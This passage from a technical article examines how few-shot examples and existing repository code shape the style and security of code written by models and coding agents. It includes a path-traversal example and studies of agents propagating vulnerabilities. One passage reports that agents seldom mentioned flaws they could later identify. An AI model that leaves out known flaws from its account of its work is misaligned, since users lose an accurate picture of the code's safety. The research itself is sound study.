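| SRACG without deciding which requests need an example | 62.37 | 82.11 |
| Full SRACG | 66.88 | 85.97 |

Plain retrieval was worse than using no example, as in the Java results from Cheng and Mastropaolo's experiment. The preference filter added about 3 points for both models. On two other benchmarks, one example was also better than several for most of the models tested. Both models in the table are old by late-2026 standards, but the advice to leave out an unnecessary example should apply to newer models more reliably than the size of the gains.

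The filter probably narrows the range of styles in the output, though Wang and colleagues measured only correctness. It ranks examples lower the more they differ from the model's default. Ranking them this way is reasonable if the default is acceptable and correctness is the only goal. But if a team's house style differs from the default, the filter removes the examples that could teach the model that style.

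### Varying only what is free

A better approach for style is to treat required and free choices separately. The prompt writer first removes every example that breaks a required style or is too unlike the request to be useful, then picks examples from the rest that differ in the choices the target leaves open.

Marginal relevance can do this if its second term measures the share of free style choices that two examples' code has in common, instead of the similarity between their requests. In the five price examples, if catching and checking are both acceptable, B scores 0.6 × 0.90 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.14 once A is selected, because it handles errors in the same way as A. C handles them differently and scores 0.6 × 0.89 − 0.4 × 0 = 0.53. The selected examples are then A and C, which are both relevant and together show both styles. If the team required catching, C would already have been excluded.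 None of the studies here tested this version, so it needs a trial before use.

Developers give similar advice. In its guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, strongly recommends using examples but warns against filling a prompt with a long list of edge cases. It suggests "a set of diverse, canonical examples that effectively portray the expected behavior". It also recommends starting with a minimal prompt and adding instructions and examples in response to failures, partly because models recall information less accurately as their context grows.

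The guide gives no experiment to support this. "Diverse" and "canonical" can also conflict if they apply to the same feature, but examples can be both if they are canonical in what the team requires and diverse in everything else. In the three teams' shared library, every example would check first, but they would differ in how they return.

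## Drawing examples at random

After removing the examples that break a required style, a programmer can draw at random from the rest. This keeps their own habits from influencing the choice. A programmer who picks three functions by hand may well pick three of their own, or three short ones that look tidy. But a random draw still reproduces the patterns in the pool. In the invented inventory of 200 functions, every function that checked first also returned early, so a random draw could never produce an example that checked first without returning early.

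Drawing examples at random breaks the link that similarity search can create between a request's topic and one team's style. Three functions drawn at random from the full 200 would all handle errors the same way only about 29 percent of the time (0.62³ + 0.38³). However, random examples are less relevant to the request. When Li, Chen and colleagues added repository code to Qwen-32B's prompts, five random snippets helped far less than five similar ones.

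### One set, fresh sets and quotas

Suppose a team accepts three ways of building a list. In its pool, 60 percent of the functions use a loop, 30 percent use a list expression and 10 percent use `map`. A prompt has room for three examples. If the pool is large, one draw hardly affects the next, so the draws are close to independent and the chances are easy to work out:

$$P(\text{no map})=0.9^3=0.729$$

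$$P(\text{only one style})=0.6^3+0.3^3+0.1^3=0.244$$

All three styles appear together only 11 percent of the time. A 95 percent chance of including `map` takes 29 draws, the smallest *n* for which $0.9^n$ is at most 0.05.

The practical effect of these odds depends on how often someone draws examples. They can draw one set and reuse it for every request, or draw a new set for each request. They can also stratify the draw by taking a fixed number of examples at random from each style. The table compares the three methods over 1,000 requests.

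| | One random set, reused | Fresh draw each time | One example from each style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that see `map` | all or none (none 73% of the time) | about 271 | 1,000 |
| Requests that see only one style | all or none (all 24% of the time) | about 244 | 0 |
| Share of `map` among all examples shown | 0, 33, 67 or 100% | about 10% | 33% |

Reusing one random set makes all 1,000 requests depend on a single draw. With a fresh draw for each request, the variation averages out across requests. About 300 of the 3,000 examples will use `map`, and 95 percent of the time the number will be between 268 and 332. But the model can't average over prompts, because it processes each one separately and its weights don't change in between. About a quarter of the requests still get a prompt with a single style, usually the loop. With fresh draws, the same request can also produce a loop one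 day and a list expression the next, which may annoy the people who maintain the code.

A stratified draw with one example from each style always includes every style, but it needs style labels for the pool, and someone has to set the quotas. With equal quotas, `map` appears more than three times as often as it does in the pool, while a prompt with ten examples could keep the pool's proportions with six, three and one. The quotas should depend on what the team wants the model to write. If the team has no preference among the three styles, equal quotas make more sense, especially since models tend to favour whatever appears most often in a prompt.

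Quotas for one choice leave all the others to chance. If a single author wrote every `map` function and used capital letters inside names, `map` and those names will appear together in every prompt. Quotas for combinations can prevent this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three ways of building a list and two naming styles make six, and four more choices with two options each would make 96. Setting quotas for one or two important choices and drawing at random within them is more practical.

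### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Larger sets make an accidental imbalance less likely and reduce the advantage of choosing examples by similarity. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, measured this advantage on open models with about 7 billion parameters. On Banking-77, a test of sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, choosing similar examples with BM25 beat random selection by 51.5 percentage points with one example in the prompt, but by only 4.9 points with 1,500. In the longest prompts, a single random set scored at most 5 points lower than examples chosen by similarity on any dataset.

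This is partly because a large random set already contains relevant examples, about 19 for each type of question if the types are equally common. Bertsch and colleagues also filled the remaining places at random once BM25 ran out of examples that shared words with the request. By that stage, the two methods select similar examples.

These are old models and mostly classification tasks, so the results are weak evidence about code. In the one test where the models wrote longer text, summarising conversations with up to a few hundred examples, retrieval sometimes did worse than random choice. Two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B, stopped improving fairly early on a task with 151 labels. Some of their gain came from learning which labels were valid, and a request for code has no such list to learn.

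Shuffling 1,000 examples in a prompt changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten, but sorting 1,169 examples by label lowered one model's score by 25.7 points. A stratified draw naturally produces examples one style at a time, so they need shuffling before they go into the prompt.

Adding more examples doesn't always close the gap between retrieval and random choice. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit promotion in text, reports that random sets of eight or fewer examples gave unstable results, and that retrieval still performed substantially better with larger sets.

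For code, a more basic problem is that large random sets can produce fewer working programs than smaller ones. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues drew their examples at random when they tested translation between six programming languages. With 25 examples, 61.8 percent of the translations by Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash compiled, compared with 53.8 and 57.4 percent respectively without examples. With 625, the rate fell back to near its starting level for some models. The share that passed all their tests also declined from its peak. Going from 25 examples to 625 multiplied the cost of a translation by Gemini 2.0 Flash by more than 21.

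Both models are well out of date, and better ones may handle more examples. Still, making the rarest style likely to appear would take 29 random draws, which would use up the range in which extra examples helped, while a quota needs only three.

### What a fresh draw costs

A model computes intermediate results for each token in a prompt, and these depend on all the tokens before it. A cache stores the results so that another prompt with the same beginning can reuse them, up to the first token that differs. Examples usually come before the request, in which case drawing new ones makes nearly the whole cache useless.

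Suppose each example and each request is 100 tokens long. With a fixed set of 200 examples, the model processes the 20,000 example tokens once and 100 new tokens per request, for a total of 120,000 over 1,000 requests. With fresh draws, it processes 20.1 million. With three examples, the totals are about 100,000 tokens for a fixed set and 400,000 for fresh draws, so caching is rarely a good reason to avoid fresh draws in a short prompt.

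Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, combined the two approaches. Their prompts began with 30 to 180 random examples, which stayed the same and came from the cache. After these came the 20 examples most similar to the request, then the request itself. To compare costs, they counted how many pairs of tokens the model's attention has to process. If *c* is the number of cached tokens, *s* the number in the similar examples and *t* the number in the request, the costs are roughly

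$$\text{all examples new}=(c+s+t)^2$$

$$\text{random part cached}=c\,(s+t)+(s+t)^2$$

With 200 examples of 100 tokens each, the count falls from 404 million pairs to 42 million, a nearly tenfold reduction. With 50 examples, it falls from 26 million to 11 million. Golchin and colleagues report similar savings, about tenfold at 200 examples and nearly twofold at 50. The pair counts cover only attention, so a provider's prices may not follow them.

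Mixing similar and random examples did as well as choosing every example by similarity, and sometimes better. On a task about choosing software tools, similar examples alone were almost no better than no examples, but random ones helped, and the mixture beat both. A variant replaced the random examples with ones that resembled typical test requests, and neither version was consistently better. The models were Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none of the tasks involved writing code.

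This method is most likely to skew coding style at the end of the prompt. Suppose the 180 cached examples have the same mix of styles as the pool, with 108 loops, 54 list expressions and 18 uses of `map`, and the 20 similar examples just before the request all use loops. Loops then make up 64 percent of the full set, up from 60 percent. But if models give extra weight to recent examples in code, as they do in other tasks, those last 20 could affect style more than their number alone would. Applying the style quotas to the similar examples as well would avoid this.

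Another compromise is to prepare ten stratified sets and rotate them. With 200 examples in each set, the model processes 200,000 tokens once each time they are cached, and every request still includes every style. The sets will differ only in features that nobody labelled, so an accidental feature found in just one set will appear in no more than a tenth of the requests.

### Whether a fixed set should be random

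If one set is going to serve every request, it may be worth choosing it carefully. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, argue that random choice is usually not the best available. Their method looks for a small set that would teach a model roughly what the whole pool would:

1. Train a short block of artificial tokens on the whole pool, using a small model. The block goes at the start of the prompt and takes the place of examples.
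2. At the start and after each of ten passes through the pool, record each example's gradient, which is the direction in which that example would change the block.
3. Build a set one example at a time, always adding the one that brings the set's average gradient closest to the pool's.
4. Try up to 32 swaps between the set and the pool, and keep those that bring the averages closer still.

With 128 examples, the method raised the average score over nine datasets from 54.0 to 58.9 percent on Llama 3 70B and from 53.2 to 58.1 percent on Qwen2.5-72B. It raised scores on five commercial models by 1.2 to 2.3 points. Excluding one task, judging the logical relation between two sentences, reduces the average gain on Qwen from 4.9 points to 3.1.

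Two of the nine datasets involved short pieces of code, and the table shows their results. The geography scores are percentages of exact matches, while the shell-command scores measure textual similarity to a reference.

| Selection method | Geography queries, Llama | Geography queries, Qwen | Shell commands, Llama | Shell commands, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (average of five sets) | 73.4 | 57.3 | 29.7 | 33.3 |
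| Clusters of similar texts | 84.6 | 61.8 | 28.4 | 40.9 |
| Gradient matching | 84.6 | 62.5 | 29.6 | 45.2 |

On the geography queries, random selection did clearly worse than gradient matching, but simple clustering did almost exactly as well. On shell commands, the result depended on the model. Gradient matching took about four to five hours to select 128 examples from a pool of 50,000, with most of that time spent on eight graphics processors, so it makes more sense to try clustering first.

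The advantage also shrank with larger sets. With 1,024 examples, the gain on the sentence task fell from 15.7 points to 3.9, and it nearly disappeared on two structured-output tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a set this large may contain enough information about the task even when drawn at random.

On the classification tasks, gradient matching chose sets with a label mix closer to the test data's than that of a typical random set. This closer match may explain part of the method's benefit, and a stratified draw achieves it directly. For style, matching the pool's average helps only if that average is the right one. If 60 percent of the pool uses loops for no good reason, 60 percent of a perfectly matched set will too.

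### One prompt, thousands of programs

An unbalanced prompt does the most damage when it is used to generate a whole data set. Developers often have a model write thousands of programs to train or test other models. If a fixed example leads the model to use a loop 90 percent of the time, about 9,000 programs in a set of 10,000 will use one. A model trained on them may learn to use loops by default, and a test set built this way would hardly check whether a tool can handle anything else. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that when a prompt contains one or a few examples, the output risks repeating their patterns.

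One early approach was to change the examples in every prompt. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their colleagues. Each prompt showed GPT-3 eight task instructions drawn at random, six from the human-written tasks and two that the model had generated earlier, and GPT-3 then wrote new ones. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six tasks from 175, so a prompt would almost never repeat. The researchers kept a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared word sequences, was below 0.7 against every existing instruction. The process produced 52,445 instructions.

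But the random draws applied only to the instructions. In a footnote, Wang and colleagues say they used a fixed set of examples when the model wrote the inputs and answers. If someone built a set of programs this way, the tasks would vary, but the same few examples would influence all the code. The filter wouldn't catch this, since it compares instructions.

Self-Instruct also found that random generation didn't balance the data within a task. When GPT-3 invented inputs for a task about spotting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. The paper solved this by listing the possible answers first and asking for an input to fit each one, which is a kind of stratified sampling. The same method works for coding style if you choose the style before asking for the program.

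### Random code as a starting point

Code Alpaca applied Self-Instruct to programming with only 21 starting tasks and one prompt template. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) considered that too narrow. In *Magicoder*, they replaced the starting tasks with fragments of real code and named the method OSS-Instruct. They took 80,000 files from open-source projects and cut 1 to 15 consecutive lines at random from each. They then gave a model one fragment at a time and had it write a problem and a solution inspired by the fragment. One line of shell script, for instance, led to a Python program that generates an error file from a dataset.

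The draw was partly stratified, with half of the fragments in Python and 5,000 from each of eight other languages. After cleaning, about 75,000 problems remained. Training on them raised the pass@1 of CodeLlama-Python 7B on HumanEval from 37.8 to 60.4 percent, a large gain at the time. Training directly on functions and comments from open-source projects made the model worse, so the rewriting mattered as well as the variety.

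A random fragment varies the topic much more reliably than the style. In the shell-script case, the model had no Python to imitate, so the style of its solution had to come from its own defaults. *SelfCodeAlign* (2024) moved even further from the original code by having the model extract programming concepts and then write tasks from those. It reports a pass@1 of 65.2 percent for this method with selected functions as starting points and 64.0 with random snippets, compared with 59.8 when the model wrote tasks straight from the code. A list of concepts keeps almost none of the original author's style, which helps if that style is unwanted but also removes stylistic variety.

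Later systems mostly extend the same approach. *Seed-Coder* (2025) adds notebooks and question-and-answer pages to the code fragments, and rewrites each request in a style drawn at random from a list. This varies the phrasing of the requests but leaves the style of the answers to the model.

More recently, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, turned source files in 11 languages into about 150 billion tokens of exercises. They chose files that implement algorithms rather than drawing files at random. For each file, a model wrote a task, an analysis, a solution and tests. Tu and colleagues then laid out the tasks and solutions in several formats, because a single template would repeat the same order and boundaries throughout the data. The formats change only what surrounds each solution. When these exercises replaced half of the ordinary code in a small model's training data,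 its average score on Python tests rose from 31.4 to 39.8 percent. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the varied formats from that of the exercises.

Two papers offer some direct evidence that variety helps, though neither result concerns coding style. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) compares sets of 5,000 similar problems with sets of 5,000 varied ones, and concludes that variety matters more than the number of problems when the training budget is small or medium. *Embedding-Driven Diversity Sampling to Improve Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) finds that, for synthetic medical notes, examples chosen for variety produce more useful training data than random examples or none.

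### Measuring variety in the output

In *Formal Disco*, Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) come closest to a measure that would work for style. They generated more than 100,000 programs in three languages that let a computer prove a program correct. The largest earlier public collection for one of these languages, Dafny, had fewer than 800 files. Each program started from a random README (the file that introduces a software project) and extracts from the language's documentation. When the ideas came only from the model, the programs converged on a few themes.

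To measure variety, Poesia and colleagues calculate the entropy of each feature, such as how deeply a program nests its loops. If $p_v$ is the share of programs in which the feature has value *v*, then

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log_2 p_v$$

A collection with only one style scores 0, however large it is. The 60/30/10 pool scores 1.30, and equal thirds score 1.58, the maximum for three styles.

Entropy can also reveal linked features, like those in the inventory of 200 functions. Error handling and return style each have an entropy of 0.96 there, out of a possible 1. Their combined entropy would be 1.92 if they were unrelated, but it is only 0.96, so the entropy of important pairs is worth calculating too.

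Most other checks compare whole texts or programs. *CodeEvo* (2025) measures variety by the average similarity of embeddings and finds its tasks and solutions about as varied as those from OSS-Instruct. *InfoSynth* (2026), which generates test problems, writes easier, equally hard and harder versions of an existing problem and keeps the two that least resemble the problems it already has. These methods could accept a set of programs that do different things in exactly the same style.

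### Leaving examples out doesn't restore variety

Leaving examples out of the prompt is not enough to get varied code, because models are repetitive without them too. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) had 24 models each write 50 solutions to each of 1,000 contest problems. Its diversity score can be read as the number of distinct algorithms among the correct solutions. Human solutions averaged 14.27, while the most varied model, a version of Gemini Flash, averaged 4.84, even though it made about twice as many attempts per problem as there were human solutions. Better prompting strategies reached at most about 70 percent of human variety.

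Pooling the solutions of all 24 models worked less well than prompting one model appropriately, so switching between models is a poor substitute for asking for variety. Jangra and Muresan also describe an experiment by Narula and colleagues in which irrelevant details, such as a project's codename or colour theme, substantially changed which algorithms a model used. Naming the algorithm was the most reliable remedy. Random details in a prompt may therefore vary the code in uncontrolled ways.

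Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, measured how repetition builds up over a long run. They asked GPT-5 mini for five ideas 200 times, with no memory of earlier answers, and counted how many ideas from the last 50 batches were near-copies of ideas from the first 50. The share was 34 percent for exam questions, 8.4 percent for creative writing prompts and 4 percent for sustainable packaging ideas. None of these tasks involved writing code.

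Their remedy has three parts. The model estimates how obvious each idea is, and the system discards the obvious ones. The system also stores embeddings of earlier ideas and rejects any new idea that is too similar to one of them. Finally, the prompt changes for every batch, listing recent ideas to avoid and neglected categories to fill. With all three, the share of near-copies fell to zero in every domain.

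That zero is weak evidence, because the memory rejects ideas using the same similarity threshold that defines a near-copy. The number of distinct groups of ideas is better evidence. In the packaging test, the full system produced 17 or 18 groups in each of three runs, while plain repetition produced 2, 14 and 17. In one run each, the memory alone produced 9 groups and changing the prompt alone produced 17, so rejecting copies evidently isn't enough if the model keeps getting the same prompt.

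Strict filtering can also leave too little data. The usual threshold left only 54 exam questions to train a classifier, and its F1 score was 12.7 percent. A looser threshold left 164 questions and raised the score to 44.9 percent.

*Iceberg* (2025) describes a similar problem with code. When its developers asked a model for reinforcement-learning programs, it kept writing the same algorithm, Q-learning. They got several other algorithms by showing the model its earlier programs and asking for something significantly different. Using examples as things to avoid seems risky for style, though, because the model may choose a new algorithm and still copy the naming and error handling of the programs in its prompt.

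### Drawing the style as well as the topic

For a data set, the safest plan is to draw the topic and the style separately:

1. Draw a topic at random, for instance from a README or a code fragment.
2. Draw a style according to the shares that the data set should have.
3. Draw an example of that style at random, and name the style in the prompt as well.
4. Generate the program and run its tests.
5. Label the style of the result, and continue until every quota is full.

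Drawing the topic and the style separately prevents a topic from always being paired with the same style. Naming the style in the prompt helps when the example alone doesn't override the model's default. The label in step 5 must be based on the finished program, because the model may not have followed either the example or the instruction.

The quotas should count only programs that pass their tests. Suppose a developer asks for equal numbers of loops, list expressions and uses of `map`, and the model follows the requested style every time. If 80 percent of the loops and list expressions pass but only 50 percent of the `map` programs do, deleting the failures leaves a set with 38 percent loops, 38 percent list expressions and 24 percent `map` programs. To get 1,000 passing programs in each style, the developer would need about 1,250 attempts each for loops and list expressions, and 2,000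 for `map`.

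## When existing code acts as the examples

A coding agent usually opens several existing files before it writes anything, and some of them may be older than the team's current rules. These files could easily influence the new code more than examples chosen for the prompt, because they come from the same project and often do almost the same job.

Zhu and colleagues measured this influence in 5,625 runs with four agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex. Most runs used a small task-management web application written in Python with the Flask framework. It had six endpoints, which are addresses that each handle one kind of request, in separate files. Three created, updated and listed tasks, and the other three did the same for projects. The agent had to add an endpoint that returns a single task.

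The new endpoint involved one of six style choices, such as how to send a task's identifier:

```python
return jsonify({"id": task.id})
return jsonify({"id": str(task.id)})
```

The first line sends a number and the second sends text. The other choices were:

- underscores or internal capitals in field names
- a yes-or-no field called `completed` or `is_completed`
- data returned directly or inside an outer layer called `data`
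- an error response built on the spot or an error raised for central code to handle
- a dictionary or a chain of `if` statements for looking up labels

When there were no endpoints to read, the agents' nearly uniform defaults were the most direct ways to write the code, such as sending the identifier as stored and adding no outer layer. Zhu and colleagues then rewrote all six endpoints to use the opposite option, and the agents followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs. For example, the agents used a dictionary for labels in 59 of 60 runs with no endpoints to read, but used a chain of `if` statements in all 60 runs when every endpoint did.

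This is a much stronger effect than Bohr's two example functions had on Gemini's docstrings. Part of the reason may be that the task description in these runs told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, although it didn't name any of the six choices. The results therefore show which code an agent treats as the convention, but they probably overstate how closely it would follow that code without being asked.

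### How many files, and which ones

Real repositories are seldom consistent. In the next set of runs, some files used the new option and the rest used the old one. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agents adopted the new option. In the first four columns, the project files used the old option, and zero, one, two or three of the task files used the new one. In the last column, only the three project files used the new option.

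| Choice | 0 task files | 1 task file | 2 task files | 3 task files | 3 project files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier as text | 0 | 22 | 82 | 100 | 0 |
| Capitals in field names | 0 | 12 | 60 | 100 | 0 |
| Outer layer around data | 0 | 0 | 7 | 78 | 0 |
| `is_` prefix | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| Central error handling | 0 | 45 | 70 | 100 | 10 |
| Dictionary for labels | 0 | 45 | 72 | 100 | 12 |
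| All six | 0 | 21 | 49 | 96 | 4 |

In the last two columns, three of the repository's six endpoints use the new option. The agents adopted it in 96 percent of runs when those three endpoints dealt with tasks, but in 4 percent when they dealt with projects. How often a style appears in a whole repository would therefore be a poor predictor of what an agent will write.

In all 45 of Sonnet's runs where some project files sent identifiers as text, the project files appeared in its context. In 22 of those runs, Sonnet explicitly discussed the conflict and still followed the task files, so it hadn't simply overlooked the project files. Project files mattered when they agreed with the task files. Sonnet added the outer layer in 8 of 15 runs when only the task files had it, and in all 15 when the project files had it too. The task files were both closer to the new code and more relevant to it,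 so the experiment can't separate the effects of closeness and relevance.

The number of files needed to change an agent's style also depended on the style choice and the agent. With one file as an example, Sonnet sent identifiers as text in 10 of 15 runs, but GPT-6 Sol did so in only one. For the dictionary choice, GPT-6 Sol switched in 12 runs and Sonnet in 4. The agents hardly ever used the `is_` prefix until all three task files had it. Agents will probably keep writing an old style for some time while a team gradually replaces it.

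Which file the team converts first also matters. Zhu and colleagues kept the number of converted files the same but changed which files used the new option. The table shows how many of 15 runs adopted the new option.

| Files with the new option | Identifiers, GPT-6 Sol | Identifiers, Opus | Field names, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Update | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| List | 0 | 0 | 11 |
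| Create and update | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Create and list | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Update and list | 15 | 15 | 9 |

GPT-6 Sol never sent identifiers as text when the examples of doing so were in the create and update files, but always did when they were in the update and list files. The only difference was that one example was in the list file instead of the create file. For Sonnet, one example in the list file worked better than two in other files. Placement had no clear effect on Opus.

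The results don't explain why the list file had so much influence. It may be because it was the only existing task endpoint that just reads tasks and returns them, as the new endpoint had to do. If so, agents look for the file that does the most similar job, much as a retrieval program does. But the placement tests covered only two choices in one small application, so a file called "list" may not have the same influence elsewhere.

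### Open-source projects without the instruction

Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. This time they gave the agents no guidance about the choice, and they rewrote the existing code for the resource that the agent had to extend and for a similar resource, if one existed.

All 945 working programs that could be classified handled errors the way the nearest code did. This is good evidence that agents imitate precedent without being told to. Changing the similar resource made no difference.

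The results for the outer layer were less uniform. Overall, 355 of 417 working programs (85 percent) matched the nearest code. All 207 programs matched when the existing code returned data directly, which is also the agents' default, but only 148 of 210 (70 percent) matched when it used an outer layer. GPT-6 Sol added the layer in at least 11 of 15 runs in every project. Sonnet always added it in two projects, but never in 30 runs in the Go project.

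### Rules that override precedent

Sometimes a team wants new code to differ from its existing code. Zhu and colleagues tested this case by making all six existing endpoints use one option and asking for a new endpoint that used the other. Some task descriptions contained a written rule that named the new option and gave it precedence over the existing code. Others contained a line of code that used the new option, without stating its priority. The table shows how many of 15 runs produced a working endpoint with the new option.

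| Choice and agent | No guidance | Code example | Written rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier as text, Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Identifier as text, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Outer layer, Sonnet | 0 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Outer layer, GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Total out of 60 | 0 | 38 | 59 | 60 |

The rule worked in 59 of 60 runs and the example in 38, but this doesn't show that words always work better than code, because only the rule specified which source should take precedence. The code example conflicted with six existing files, and the agent had to choose between them. GPT-6 Sol followed the example every time, while Sonnet usually followed the files. A code example with the words "this takes precedence over existing endpoints" might have done as well as the rule, but the experiment didn't test this. Adding the full rule to the example fixed all of Sonnet's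 failures.

The rule can go in an instruction file instead of the task description. Claude Code and Codex can load such a file from the repository at the start of a session (`CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code, `AGENTS.md` for Codex). A rule in this file worked in all 60 runs in the small application. In the four open-source projects, it raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120, and the three failures were all by Sonnet in the same project.

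These tests used one rule at a time, whereas a real instruction file may contain dozens. In *Harness engineering*, Lopopolo (2026) describes how a team at OpenAI used Codex to write all the code for a product of about a million lines in five months. The team first tried a single large `AGENTS.md`, but it took up space that the agent needed for the task and the code, its rules went out of date, and it was hard to check. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that mainly points to other documents. This is one team's account and includes no measurements, but the problems it describes are likely in any long instruction file. The few rules that contradict existing code probably most need to be in the short file, since an agent that never opens the longer documents will follow the code.

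### Copied vulnerabilities

In the experiments so far, both options were acceptable. An agent can also copy code that is unsafe. Suppose an application has this function for reading invoices:

```python
def read_invoice(folder, name):
    return open(folder + "/" + name).read()
```

The existing line works for ordinary file names, but a user who enters `../passwords.txt` can read a file outside the folder, a flaw called path traversal. An agent writing `read_receipt` may well use the same line, and tests with ordinary file names will pass.

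Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether this happens with recent agents. Their first experiment had 96 tasks, with 24 web applications in each of four programming frameworks. The agent had to write a new application in a repository that already contained up to five finished ones, none of which it needed for the task. Each finished application had a secure and an insecure version, and both passed the same functional tests. After the agent finished, the researchers tested whether its application worked and then attacked it.

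Compared with an empty repository, insecure applications already in the repository lowered the share of new applications that were both correct and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points across three agents. The drop was largest for GLM 5.3, at 4.5 points, and smallest for Claude Opus 5, at 2.1. Existing secure applications raised the share by 4.4 points on average, and by 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These effects are small, but the agents did not need to open the existing applications.

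The second experiment used 20 tasks from five established projects in C and C++. In these languages, a program can read or write outside its allotted memory if the programmer leaves out a check. The researchers removed a piece of code at the site of a known memory bug and asked the agent to write it again from a description. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the repository had the necessary check and one in which it did not.

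In one task from OpenSC, a smart card software project, the agent had to build a file path by adding two bytes to an existing one. Another file contained similar logic, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the length first only when that file did.

Across five agents, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower with the insecure code than with the secure code. The difference ranged from 25 points to 49 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91 to 42 percent.

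The 35.4-point figure for the C and C++ tasks combines the harm done by insecure code with the help given by secure code, so it isn't comparable with 3.4. Sun and colleagues couldn't test these tasks without surrounding code because the tasks depend on the rest of the repository. The corresponding figure for the web applications is 7.8 points. That is still far below 35.4, and the researchers suggest that agents copy more when they have to rely on existing code to do the task.

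The choice of tasks probably contributed too. The researchers selected places where the repository contained closely similar code, and much new code has no such counterpart. They also counted a C or C++ result as a success if the project compiled and one known attack no longer worked, a weaker standard than they used for the web applications. The 35.4 points are best read as the effect of having a close precedent, not as the average effect of a flaw somewhere in a repository.

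Further tests with the web applications support this interpretation. When the neighbours had only flaws that couldn't occur in the new application, the effects were small and inconsistent. Flaws that carried over were mostly of the same type as those in the existing code. Five relevant neighbours also had more effect than one, whether the effect was good or bad. Each copied flaw could become another example for the next agent, creating a cycle, but the experiments covered only one round of changes.

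### "Follow the style" and "be careful"

Developers often tell agents to follow the style of the repository. Sun and colleagues added a version of this instruction that asked the agent to explore how the existing code was organised and use the same structure and style, without mentioning security. With this instruction, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure surrounding code on the web applications rose from 4.5 to 9.0 points. Secure surrounding code also helped more. In C and C++, the difference between results with secure and insecure surrounding code grew for all five agents and reached 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

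The instruction to match existing code evidently doesn't limit an agent to copying names and layout. The agent can also copy a missing check, because the omission is part of how the code looks and nothing marks it as a mistake. Someone who wants the agent to copy only the naming style should say so.

Another prompt told agents to be careful with existing code and not to carry over its bugs. In C and C++, this improved results when the surrounding code was insecure and narrowed the difference for every agent. On the web applications, it brought Opus 5 back to the level it reached in an empty repository and partly helped GLM 5.3, but GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than with no instruction.

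With the warning, agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code than when told to follow the style. To avoid only the bugs, an agent would have to judge each pattern separately. The results suggest that agents instead relied less on existing code in general, so they copied fewer of its omissions but also fewer of its checks. A more specific warning might avoid this problem. For example, "Reject file names that lead outside the folder, even if existing functions accept them" states what the new code must do, so the agent doesn't need to work out which parts of the old code to distrust. None of the prompts in the study was this specific.

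A third prompt added one sentence asking the agent to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities, without mentioning existing code. It made web applications substantially more secure when there was no neighbouring code, and secure neighbouring code then added little or nothing. In C and C++, GPT-5.6 Sol's results rose from 91 to 100 percent with secure neighbouring code and from 42 to 68 percent with insecure neighbouring code. The sentence was worth adding, but a 32-point gap remained between the two settings. Across the five agents, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained with either the warning or the security reminder.

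### Agents can often find the flaw afterwards

Limited security knowledge does not fully explain why the agents copied these flaws. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable C and C++ code from three agents and asked each agent whether the code it had just written contained any bugs. The agents identified the exact flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average, ranging from 64.2 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Naming a different bug or giving a general warning did not count.

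In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5 percent of cases, it said it was following another place in the code, and that place had a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own output may not be accurate, but the experiment had already shown that the surrounding code influenced the agent, since nothing else differed between the two versions of each task.

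Agents rarely mentioned the flaw without being asked. Opus 5.5 warned about it in its final message in 11.8 percent of vulnerable cases, and Opus 5 did so in 5.9 percent. The other three agents never did.

Asking for a review after the code is finished therefore takes little extra work and is likely to help. It can't replace security tests, because even if the review caught 70 percent of copied flaws and the agent fixed all of those correctly, 30 percent would remain. The 70 percent figure comes only from code known to be vulnerable, so it doesn't show how often the agents would report the same bug in code that doesn't have it. A reviewer who receives many false alarms may start to ignore warnings.

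### Code labelled as bad

Another idea is to leave bad code visible to the model but label it as bad. Commented-out code is a natural test, because the programmer has already disabled it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Comment Traps*, found commented-out code in 85 percent of 6,403 popular Python repositories.

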